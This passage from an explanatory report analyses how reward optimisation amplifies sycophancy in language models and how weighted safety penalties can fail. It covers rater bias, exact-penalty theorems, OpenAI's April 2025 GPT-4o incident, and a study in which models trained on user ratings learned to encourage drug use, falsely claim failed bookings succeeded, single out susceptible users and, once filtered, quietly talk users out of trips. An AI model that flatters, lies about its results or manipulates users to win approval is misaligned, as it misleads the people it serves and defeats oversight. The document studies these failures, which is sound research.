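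For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance takes a simpler form. Let p₁ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the false belief and p₀ the share that correct it. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(βr) within the two groups. Then

change in agreeing share = p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀) / (p₁m₁ + p₀m₀).

Equivalently, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.

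Suppose 20% of the starting model's responses agree, and every agreeing response receives one unit of reward more than every correcting one. The odds of agreement start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. At a pressure of β = 1 they become 0.25 × e ≈ 0.68, so 40% of responses agree. At β = 3 they become 0.25 × e³ ≈ 5.0, or 83%. If correcting responses receive the extra unit instead, agreement falls to about 1% at β = 3.

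| Agreeing share at the start | Which responses earn one unit more | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Agreeing | 40% | 83% |
| 20% | Correcting | 8% | 1% |
| 1% | Agreeing | 3% | 17% |

The last row concerns a model that rarely gives in to the user. Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is proportional to p₁p₀, which is close to zero when the starting model is confident of its answer, and they conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. That holds only under moderate pressure, since in the example the share of answers that give in grows from 1% to 60% at β = 5. Confidence delays the amplification but prevents it only if the starting model never gives in.

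At very low pressure e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change in the agreeing share is approximately β · p₁ · p₀ times the reward tilt, which is the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses on prompts where the user is wrong. In the example the tilt is 1, and the approximation gives a rise of 1.6 percentage points at β = 0.1, which matches the exact figure. At β = 1 it gives 16 points, but the true rise is 20. Theorem 2 generalises this result. If agreement and reward have a positive covariance on average across prompts, every sufficiently small amount of pressure increases sycophancy, though the theorem does not give a bound on how small the pressure must be.

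Best-of-n works the same way, with ranks in place of rewards. If U is a response's position in the reward ranking, from 0 to 1, Theorem 3 gives the change as n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)). In the example, agreeing responses occupy the top fifth of the ranking, so best-of-n selects one unless all n draws are corrections. The agreeing share is therefore 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 59% with four samples and 97% with 16. The size of the reward gap does not affect this share, so agreeing responses that beat every correction by 0.01 are selected as often as ones that win by five points.

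### Why the average can mislead

Reward tilt compares average rewards, but strong optimisation depends on the highest rewards in each group, because e^(βr) grows so fast. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the tilt favours agreement but a few very high-scoring corrections dominate as optimisation pressure rises. The tilt can also favour correction while a few very high-scoring agreeing responses come to dominate, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on the tilt as a safety check.

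Suppose that every correcting response earns 1 point, 99% of agreeing responses earn 0, and the remaining 1% are so charming that they earn 5. The average reward for agreement is only 0.05, so the tilt is a reassuring −0.95. Agreement starts at a 20% share and falls to 14% at β = 0.5, but then rises to 19% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. By then, nearly all the agreeing responses are charming ones, which made up only 0.2% of the starting model's output. A developer who measured the average tilt and trained only a little would see the expected improvement, but further training would soon reverse it.

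The reward distributions that Shapira and colleagues plot for three individual prompts are skewed to varying degrees, so a difference between the tails is a realistic possibility. Three prompts are too few to show how often such a difference reverses the direction of training in practice.

### From raters' choices to reward tilt

To connect the tilt to the people who supply the comparisons, Shapira and colleagues define rater bias, B, using mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. Only these pairs compare agreement with correction directly. For each pair, they take the probability P that a rater prefers the agreeing response and convert it to log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). B is the average of these log-odds over the mixed pairs that the starting model would produce.

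Log-odds are the natural unit because, in the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. A tilt of 1, as in the worked example, means that raters choose the agreeing response in about 73% of mixed pairs. Theorem 4 states that B and the tilt have the same sign if some set of scores reproduces the raters' probabilities exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. The proof shows that they are equal under these conditions.

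A much weaker preference is enough under strong pressure. If raters chose the agreeing response 55% of the time in every mixed pair, the tilt would be only 0.2. At a pressure of 20, the optimal policy would still agree 93% of the time, up from 20%. Real training runs may stop well short of the optimum, but the calculation shows why a bias that is hard to notice in the comparisons can be obvious in the finished model.

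Counting how often raters prefer agreement does not reliably measure B. Suppose that 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, yet the average log-odds are −0.09, because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average can be negative even if raters almost always prefer the agreeing response.

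However, a negative tilt of this kind gives little protection, because optimisation removes only the crude flattery and keeps the kind that raters like. In this example, agreement still rises from 20% to 25% at β = 1 and 43% at β = 3.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula at all, for example if raters prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Theorem 5 covers this case with a margin of error. If all the probabilities for mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted probabilities are off by ε on average, then

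tilt ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the margin is 0.22, which is equivalent to choosing agreement about 56% of the time. A bias above the margin guarantees a positive tilt. Below the margin, the tilt can be positive or negative, and Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which B is 0.32 and the tilt is −0.07.

Rater bias in this sense is a preference for whatever the user believes. Raters can favour agreement both with a prompt that calls climate change a hoax and with one that exaggerates its effects, so collecting prompts from both sides of a debate would not remove the bias. Raters might favour responses that agree with the user because these seem supportive or spare the user embarrassment. They might also share the user's misconception and prefer the answer that seems true to them. If shared misconceptions cause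 the bias, it should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this practice produces more sycophantic models than using independent raters, but they have not tested it.

### Testing the sign of the tilt

Shapira and colleagues tested how common positive tilt is, using factual questions from the test set released by Sharma and colleagues. Each prompt either added a hint, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 correcting ones by giving a model opposite instructions. They scored all 128 with open reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

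The tilt was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts, but on most prompts the reward models scored the correction higher. The share of prompts with a positive tilt was similar for all three models, which suggests that increasing model size alone does not fix the problem, at least within the range of sizes tested.

The percentage is best treated as approximate. The instruction to support the user may have produced a warmer or more confident style, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the tilt may reflect style. The question set also includes prompts where agreeing with the user is hardly an error. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer. A positive tilt on such prompts would be a sign that the reward model was working.

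The second experiment tested whether the sign of the tilt predicts whether optimisation increases or reduces sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts by tilt and then applied best-of-n to a different model, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, without telling it to agree or disagree. Both groups of prompts were subject to the same reward model and optimisation pressure. As n grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts with positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with negative tilt.

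The test's design guaranteed some of this success, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the responses. The test still shows that a tilt found in staged responses carries over to responses another model generates on its own. It did not involve human raters, so the link from rater bias to the tilt still rests on the theorems and the earlier analysis of Anthropic's data.

Shapira and colleagues also compared the Llama model with an existing version trained with reinforcement learning, and found that version more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts, even though the tilt is negative on most of them. A reward can favour correction on most prompts and still make a model more sycophantic overall, because agreement that starts low has further to rise than to fall. Suppose that 35% of prompts have a tilt of +1, the rest have a tilt of −1, and the agreeing share starts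 at 20% everywhere. At β = 1 the gains and losses cancel out and the overall share stays at 20%. At β = 3 the share rises to 83% on the first group and falls to 1% on the second, for an overall rate of 30%. Whether this explains the Llama result is uncertain, because the more sycophantic version was not trained for the experiment.

This changes how the third premise of the argument about safety terms applies to sycophancy. More optimisation is harmful where the reward favours agreement and helpful where it favours correction, provided that the upper tails of the reward distributions favour the same behaviour as the averages. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would stop training from making the model agree more, but they have not tested the penalty in training.

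### Approval of people's conduct

Answers to factual questions can be checked, but when a user asks for personal advice, the user's approval may be the only signal available. Cheng and colleagues studied this kind of advice by giving 11 models three kinds of text: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been blamed by the forum's community, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts. In one of these statements, the writer was considering copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

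For the requests for advice, another language model judged whether each reply endorsed the user's action. Among replies that took an explicit position, the endorsement rate averaged 87% for the models and was 39% for human advice from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists. The forum posts were selected so that the community never sided with the writer, but the models did so in 51% of cases. They endorsed 47% of the harmful acts on which they took a position.

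Cheng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The underlying gaps are in percentage points, although the phrase reads like a relative increase. On requests for advice, the models' rate was 87% and the human rate was 39%, a gap of 48 points and a ratio of about 2.2. A relative increase of 49% would have given a rate of only 58%. The 49% figure is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the last of these has no human rate to compare it with.

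The rate also depends on excluding replies that took no explicit position, which were the majority. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, lists the counts for each model. Across all replies to requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action in about 25% and people in 12%, though two of the models were at about the human rate or slightly below it. The difference in explicit disapproval is larger, at 19% of replies for people and 3% for the models.

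The same counts make some results for individual models look less dramatic. GPT-5 took a position on only 8% of the harmful acts and endorsed 57% of those, so its endorsements amount to about 4% of all its replies.

The park example shows another limit of these measurements, which is that none of them tests how the model judges the same dispute from the other person's side. They show that the models are more approving than people are, but part of that difference may be leniency towards everyone. The human judgements used for comparison also reflect the standards of particular American communities, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

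The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70–85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, though this is the developer's own figure. It has since released several newer models.

### What users prefer

The rest of the study tested the effect on people. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes where the Reddit community had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Each read either an approving reply or a critical one. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to either approve or disapprove of the user's actions.

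Approval made people rate their own behaviour as more right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones.

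One of the experiments also varied the tone of the reply, from warm and informal to neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to make amends. The reply's verdict did change people's judgement, which supports the distinction between politeness and sycophancy.

Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the experiment with real conflicts, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use the model again and reported 8–9% more trust in it. A reward model trained on ratings like these would probably acquire a positive tilt on this kind of prompt. The ratings don't show how large the tilt would be, because each participant saw only one version rather than choosing between two.

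The live chats also compared approval with harsh criticism. The critical model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. Participants may have been reacting to the harshness, and might have liked a tactful, balanced adviser at least as much as a flattering one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Since the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, the approving model may sometimes have been right. The experiment is better evidence that approval is persuasive and popular than that it leads people to the wrong conclusion.

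People do not always like sycophancy. In a randomised study from 2024, María Victoria Carro found that sycophancy reduced participants' trust in an assistant, including when they could check its answers. The harm from flattery may be easier to notice when there is a fact to check than when the subject is a quarrel with a friend. If so, user ratings would encourage sycophancy most on questions where mistakes are hardest to detect. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT users to help train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for being too sycophantic.

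## What a weighted safety term can and cannot guarantee

If a reward favours flattery because raters prefer it, developers can subtract points for flattery. Whether this works under heavy optimisation depends on the first premise of the argument about safety terms, that a weighted term puts only a finite penalty on harm, which a large enough gain elsewhere in the reward can outweigh.

### The penalty weight as a price

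Under the objective R − λC, policy B ranks above a less harmful policy A when

R_B − R_A > λ(C_B − C_A).

This makes λ a price, in units of reward, for one unit of measured harm.

R and C are averages over everything the policy might do, so the penalty for a possible harm is scaled by its probability. If a disaster counts as one unit of harm and λ is 1,000, a response with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the disaster loses 0.1 points, which it can make up by being slightly more pleasing.

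In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained language models under penalties like these. At each step of a task, an AI agent either proceeds or asks for help, and an overseer either trusts the agent or checks its plan. The overseer, which is also a language model in this experiment, can stop a bad action only if the agent has asked.

In one task, a user wants the agent to open their smart lock to everyone they invited to a party by email. If the agent doesn't check first, it has an 80% chance of letting in the wrong people, which carries a penalty of 40 points. It loses 3 points for asking and 3 for checking, so it gives up 6 points to avoid an expected loss of 32. If the chance of a mistake were 10%, the expected loss would be 4 points, and the best policy would be not to ask, leaving aside the rewards for finishing the task. A stranger with access to the house would be as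 dangerous as before, but not asking may still be sensible, since overseers have limited time.

The first premise is therefore true of any finite λ. But the safety term gives way only if some harmful response gets enough reward to offset the penalty, and developers may be able to set λ above the highest reward that any harmful response could get.

### When a penalty works as well as a ban

In the courier example, the brisk plan gains 6 parcels for 4 minutes of speeding and the reckless plan gains 30 for 20. Both gain 1.5 parcels per minute, so any λ above 1.5 makes the careful plan best. The motorway loop gains 60 parcels for 20 minutes of speeding, which raises the threshold to 3. With λ at 3.1, the fine leads to the same plan as an outright ban on speeding, and raising λ to 310 doesn't change that plan.

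The same reasoning works whenever we know G, the most task reward that any policy can gain over the best harmless one, and c, the least harm that any harmful policy causes. A penalty weight above G/c then makes every harmful policy score worse than the best harmless one. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact because it gives the same solution as a constraint forbidding harm.

If there is no smallest harm, an exact penalty may not exist. Suppose that the courier can speed for any fraction of a minute, and that t minutes of speeding bring √t extra parcels. A hundredth of a minute brings a tenth of a parcel, which is 10 parcels per minute. A ten-thousandth of a minute brings 100 per minute. The rate keeps rising without limit as t shrinks, so no finite fine λ exceeds it for every t. The courier's best choice is to speed for 1/(4λ²) minutes, so raising the fine can reduce speeding to almost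 nothing but never stops it.

For a limit above zero, the standard tool is the Lagrange multiplier. Instead of maximising E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d, one maximises

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d).

In many problems, including the standard ones in reinforcement learning, some value of λ makes the solution to the constrained problem also maximise this sum. That λ is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit d is loosened. If raising the limit on speeding from five minutes to six would allow 1.5 more parcels, the matching fine is 1.5 parcels per minute of speeding.

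*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves an exact-penalty theorem for controllers, such as the software that steers a robot. The controller receives a fixed penalty when it enters a failure state. Some other states are doomed, meaning that failure has not happened yet but can no longer be prevented. A robot that has driven off a shelf and is still falling is in such a state. Future rewards count for less than immediate ones, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

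The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that every doomed state leads to failure within some fixed time. There is then a finite penalty above which every optimal controller avoids failure wherever possible and performs the task as well as any safe controller could. Larger penalties do no harm, since such a controller never incurs them if it starts from a safe state.

The penalty may have to be very large, because discounting shrinks its effect on the earlier decision that leads to failure. In one example, a robot loses a point per unit of time while it drives along a shelf, gains a point per unit of time while it falls, and receives the penalty when it hits the ground. With the discounting that Massiani and colleagues use, a reward loses about 63% of its value for each unit of time it is delayed. Their formula gives a minimum penalty of 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, about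 295 if it lasts five, and about 44,000 if it lasts ten. They advise penalising the earliest event in the chain that leads to failure, which here is leaving the shelf.

The threshold also depends on how well the rest of the reward describes the task. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to reach a stable orbit. When they rewarded only the exact target state, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave one point for being near the right altitude at any speed, the controller needed a penalty of 111 to be safe everywhere.

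Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the theorem extends to neural network policies. Updating a network's estimate for a dangerous state also changes its estimates for safe ones, so a step in the proof no longer holds.

A KL penalty adds a further difficulty for language models, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every response the starting model could produce. Suppose a harmful response earns one extra point of reward but contains one unit of harm, for which the safety term subtracts λ points. At optimisation pressure β, training multiplies the odds of that response by e^(β(1−λ)). If 1% of the starting model's responses are harmful, then β = 3 and λ = 5 reduce the rate to about six in 100 million, which is not zero but is as good as a ban for most purposes.

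### How rare violations raise the threshold

Overman and Bayati give an explicit threshold for their oversight problem. The agent and the overseer share a reward that subtracts λ for every unsafe action, c_ask for every question and c_over for every check. According to their Theorem 5, every policy that maximises this reward is safe if

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η).

Any policy that is not perfectly safe has a probability of at least η of taking an unsafe action at some point.

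The proof compares the worst safe policy with the best unsafe one. The worst a safe policy can do is ask and check at every step for ever, which gives a discounted total loss of (c_ask + c_over)/(1 − γ), because 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ). An unsafe policy incurs the penalty λ with probability at least η, so its expected loss is at least λη. If λη is larger than the total loss from constant oversight, every unsafe policy is worse than every safe one.

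If the costs sum to 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, constant oversight has a total discounted cost of 1/0.01 = 100 points. The safety weight λ must exceed this total divided by η, the lowest violation probability an unsafe policy can have. λ must therefore exceed 10,000 if η is 0.01, and 100 million if η is one in a million.

Taken literally, the assumption about η fails for policies that choose actions at random. Such a policy could take an unsafe action with arbitrarily small probability, so no positive η covers them all. The assumption can hold for policies that always take the same action in the same situation, if the number of situations is finite. That is enough for the result to hold, because in such problems no random policy does better than the best of these. But a language model may encounter so many situations that η could still be tiny.

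The proof also applies the full penalty λ to a violation whenever it happens, although the model discounts everything else that happens later. The threshold can therefore be too low for delayed harm. With discounting, the penalty for a violation 100 steps into the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰λ, or about 0.37λ, so λ must be about 27,300 instead of 10,000 for the same argument to work. At 500 steps, it must be about 1.5 million. The required λ grows exponentially with the delay, as in the theorem on controllers.

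Much smaller weights can work in practice. Overman and Bayati also trained an agent to cross a small grid containing lava, with λ = 50, a discount factor of 0.99 and penalties of 0.1 each for asking and checking. The formula gives a threshold of 20/η, so 50 is guaranteed to be enough only if every unsafe policy has more than a 40% chance of a violation. Yet the share of runs with a violation fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations. The theorem gives a sufficient weight, but developers would have to find the smallest one that works by testing.

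### Cancelling the reward for agreement

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues calculate the exact penalty that stops training from making a model agree more often. On prompts where the user is wrong, they subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with the user.

Without the penalty, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, the ratio of the average e^(βr) among agreeing responses to the average among correcting ones. The penalty multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ), so the odds stay the same if e^(βλ) = m₁/m₀, which gives

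λ* = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀).

If this number is negative, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. Theorem 6 also shows that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the one training would have produced without the penalty.

The model in the earlier example starts out agreeing 20% of the time and receives one extra unit of reward for every agreeing response. Here m₁/m₀ is e^β, so λ* is 1 at every level of pressure. The table gives the share of agreeing responses after optimisation.

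| Penalty λ | Net tilt | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 40% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 29% | 53% | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 13% | 5% | 0.2% |

At β = 3, a penalty of 0.5 reduces agreement from 83% to 53%. But agreement still increases the total reward, so more optimisation pressure raises it to 97%. With a penalty of 1.5, agreement lowers the total reward, and the same pressure reduces sycophancy. In this example, optimisation strengthens whichever preference remains after the penalty, so a λ that is too small only delays sycophancy.

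The change is more abrupt with best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of responses. Any penalty below 1 leaves all agreeing responses at the top, so best-of-16 still picks one 97% of the time. Any penalty above 1 moves them all to the bottom, and best-of-16 almost never picks one. Real reward scores overlap more than this, which would make the change more gradual.

When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty depends on the optimisation pressure, β. In the earlier example, where a few charming responses that agree with the user score very high, no penalty is needed at β = 1. The penalty needed is 1.7 at β = 2, 2.5 at β = 3 and 3.5 at β = 10. If developers set the penalty at 1.7 and later raise β from 2 to 3, agreement rises from 20% to 71%.

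Even the exact penalty controls only how often the model agrees. It subtracts the same amount from every agreeing response, so the charming ones keep their advantage over the others. With the exact penalty at β = 3, the model still agrees 20% of the time, but nearly all of its agreeing responses are now charming, compared with 1% before training. Users may find these responses harder to recognise as sycophantic. The constraint also uses the starting model as its baseline, so any sycophancy the model already had remains.

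Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single global penalty, λ, which keeps agreement from rising on average. Agreement can still rise sharply on some prompts. Suppose that half the prompts have a tilt of 0.5, the other half have a tilt of 2, and the model starts by agreeing 20% of the time on both. At β = 3, a global penalty of about 1.7 keeps the overall rate at 20%, but agreement falls below 1% on the first half and almost doubles, to about 39%, on the second. On any prompt whose tilt exceeds the global penalty, the reward still favours agreement, and stronger optimisation makes the model more sycophantic.

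According to Shapira and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman tested a global penalty in 2024 by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward, and found that best-of-n then selected less sycophantic responses. Papadatos and Freedman also showed that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, can supply such a signal. This is evidence that a global penalty can work when selection is the only form of optimisation. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty of their own, which is still untested, and leave open how much of the benefit of ordinary preference training would survive it.

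### Conditions that can fail

A fixed weight, λ, can match a constraint only if there is a smallest possible violation (in size or in probability) and λ suits the optimisation pressure. The other rewards must also be limited, the measure of harm accurate and the scales stable.

When the other rewards are all pass-or-fail checks, their total has a known limit. Three checks worth one point each add up to at most three points, so a four-point penalty for failing a safety check always outweighs them. Reward models usually have no such limit, so unless developers cap the score, they don't know the largest possible gain when training begins.

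As with the courier's tunnel, no penalty applies to harm that goes unrecorded. Suppose a detector misses one in 20 agreeing responses, perhaps because they endorse the user's belief only implicitly. These missed responses make up 1% of the starting model's output, and they keep their one-point advantage whatever λ is. If the penalty removed every other agreeing response, the missed ones would still account for 20% of the output at β = 3 and more than 99% at β = 10. Shapira and colleagues regard keeping the detector reliable under optimisation as the main practical challenge, because neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement.

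Developers also have to know when the user is wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right.

The scale of the other rewards can change while λ stays the same. Suppose that raters chose the agreeing response in 73% of mixed pairs, which gives a tilt of 1, and that a new group chooses it in 82%. The next reward model will then have a tilt of about 1.5, and a penalty of 1 that previously held agreement at 20% will let it reach 97% at β = 10. Adding another reward to the sum can have the same effect if harmful responses score well on it. A weight that was safe for one version of a model therefore needs retesting whenever the reward changes.

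Setting λ extremely high would guard against some of these changes, but it has drawbacks. If the detector mistakes tactful corrections for agreement, a huge penalty removes the tact along with the flattery. Massiani and colleagues expect that penalising failure will also harm performance in systems where some risk of failure is unavoidable. They recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough, because very large penalties can cause numerical problems and make a learning system explore too little.

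### Trade-offs that no fixed weight selects

A ban can be expressed simply as a large fine, but a limit that tolerates some harm is harder to express that way. With a five-minute limit on every shift, the courier's best permitted plan is the brisk one. Under a fine, the reckless plan scores highest when λ is below 1.5, and the careful plan scores highest when λ is above 1.5. At exactly 1.5, all three plans score 40, so no fine makes the courier prefer the brisk plan to both others.

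If the brisk plan delivered 45 parcels instead of 46, no value of λ would make it even tie for the best score. It would beat the careful plan only with λ below 1.25 and the reckless plan only with λ above about 1.56. A weighted sum can select a compromise only if the compromise is at least as good as some mixture of the extremes. The brisk plan would not meet this condition, because a courier who drove recklessly on one shift in five and carefully on the others would average 46 parcels with the same four minutes of speeding.

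If the limit applies to the average shift, such mixtures are allowed. The best policy is then to drive recklessly on one shift in four, which gives an average of five minutes and 47.5 parcels per shift. A fixed fine cannot make this the single best policy either, because at λ = 1.5 the policy scores the same as driving recklessly on every shift.

Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a controller that can stay safe for no reward or fail for a reward of 1. It may fail in at most 10% of cases. With a penalty below 10, the best policy always fails, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every failure rate from 0% to 100% scores the same. The Lagrange multiplier exists and is 10, but training with that penalty could produce any of these policies, including one that always fails.

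The KL penalty in language-model training removes such ties. In the sycophancy example, a penalty of 1 cancels the tilt, and agreement stays at 20% because any move away from the starting model would incur a KL penalty with no offsetting gain. Each λ has a single optimal policy, and the share of agreeing responses changes smoothly with λ, so developers can in principle tune a fixed weight to reach any intermediate level of agreement.

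Strong optimisation pressure makes the penalty hard to tune. At β = 3, raising the penalty from 0.54 to 1.52 reduces agreement from 50% to 5%. At β = 100, which corresponds to a KL-penalty strength of 0.01, raising it from 0.986 to 1.016 has the same effect. At that pressure, a small error in λ, or a small difference in tilt between two prompts, determines whether the model nearly always agrees or hardly ever does.

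### A sweep of penalty weights in simulated driving

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, tested how well tuning works for a simulated car. They trained driving policies on a fixed set of recorded drives, without any further practice, and used the objective

R − w_crash · C_crash − w_speed · C_speed.

They kept the weight on speeding at 1 and tried weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 on crashes. None of these produced a satisfactory policy. With a small crash weight, the policy often exceeded the crash limit to earn more reward, and a larger weight did not reliably reduce the violations. Their method, which trains on crashes, speeding and reward in order of priority, met both safety limits and earned a high reward.

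This is consistent with the exact-penalty theorem, which describes the optimal policy rather than the one a learning algorithm finds. Yang and colleagues say that the right weights depend heavily on which drives are in the data and on how the algorithm treats actions missing from it. Another possible reason is that a crash weight of 5,000 also multiplies every error in the estimated crash risk by 5,000, and those errors may outweigh the differences in driving quality.

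The comparison is partly between fixed and adjustable weights. In the reward phase, Yang and colleagues' method also subtracts a penalty for unsafe driving, but it raises the penalty weight while the measured cost is above its limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The test is also narrow, covering four settings of one weight in one driving environment, and they tuned the other training settings by hand.

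Evidence from other control tasks supports fixed penalties more strongly. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which penalty methods found policies that satisfied the constraints and outperformed constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm designed to enforce constraints. None of these driving and robot experiments used a language model or a learned reward model, so their policies had less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward.

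## Cases where a safety signal was outweighed or displaced in training

Evidence about language models is harder to obtain because developers rarely publish how they weight their rewards. Most of it comes from their incident reports and from smaller experiments in which researchers changed one part of training at a time.

The safety signal in these cases may be a reward, a penalty or a set of training examples. Another part of the objective can outweigh it by favouring the unwanted behaviour more strongly. In displacement, the signal suppresses the flaw it targets but a related flaw gets worse. In spread, a reward meant for one situation changes behaviour in others.

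### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI makes such updates by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

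This could happen because the tilts of the separate rewards add up in a weighted sum. Suppose the original reward has a tilt of −0.5, each of two changes adds 0.3, and the starting model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time. At an optimisation pressure of 10, the optimal policies would behave as follows.

| Reward | Tilt | Agreeing share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5 | 0.2% |
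| With either change | −0.2 | 3% |
| With both changes | +0.1 | 40% |

Each change tested alone would increase sycophancy only slightly, and a tester might well miss the increase. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI has released none of its own.

Before launch, the new model generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new model to a small share of users. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were a poor check on a model that had just been trained to get good ratings. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later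 called wrong.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The revised training signal would still be a weighted sum, with a different measure of what users want.

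This is the best-known case of one reward outweighing another in a deployed language model, but the evidence for that explanation is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published neither the reward weights nor an ablation, an experiment that retrains the model without one of the changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed compared with the other changes. It is also unclear whether stronger optimisation played any part. The company changed the objective, and nothing in its account suggests that the old one would have failed if training had continued for longer.

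### Thumbs-up from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) isolates the effect of user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In some conversations the user felt tempted by drugs or violence and wanted encouragement. In others the user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see.

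The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of these situations. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. In the conversations about personal problems, the harmful behaviour still emerged when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

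Williams and colleagues then mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, however, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safety data was working. A likely reason is that the safety examples covered other kinds of conversation, so even a large share of them had little influence on the conversations where the harmful behaviour occurred.

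Filtering worked better. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the model could learn from them, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the error and began talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than the lie, which users would soon have discovered.

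The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment can't show how often real users do so. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings, in which users enjoy the harmful action and then rate the conversation more highly, is unrealistic. The result for 2% of users partly answers this objection, because it requires only a small group who judge poorly what to reward.

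### How much a weight counts

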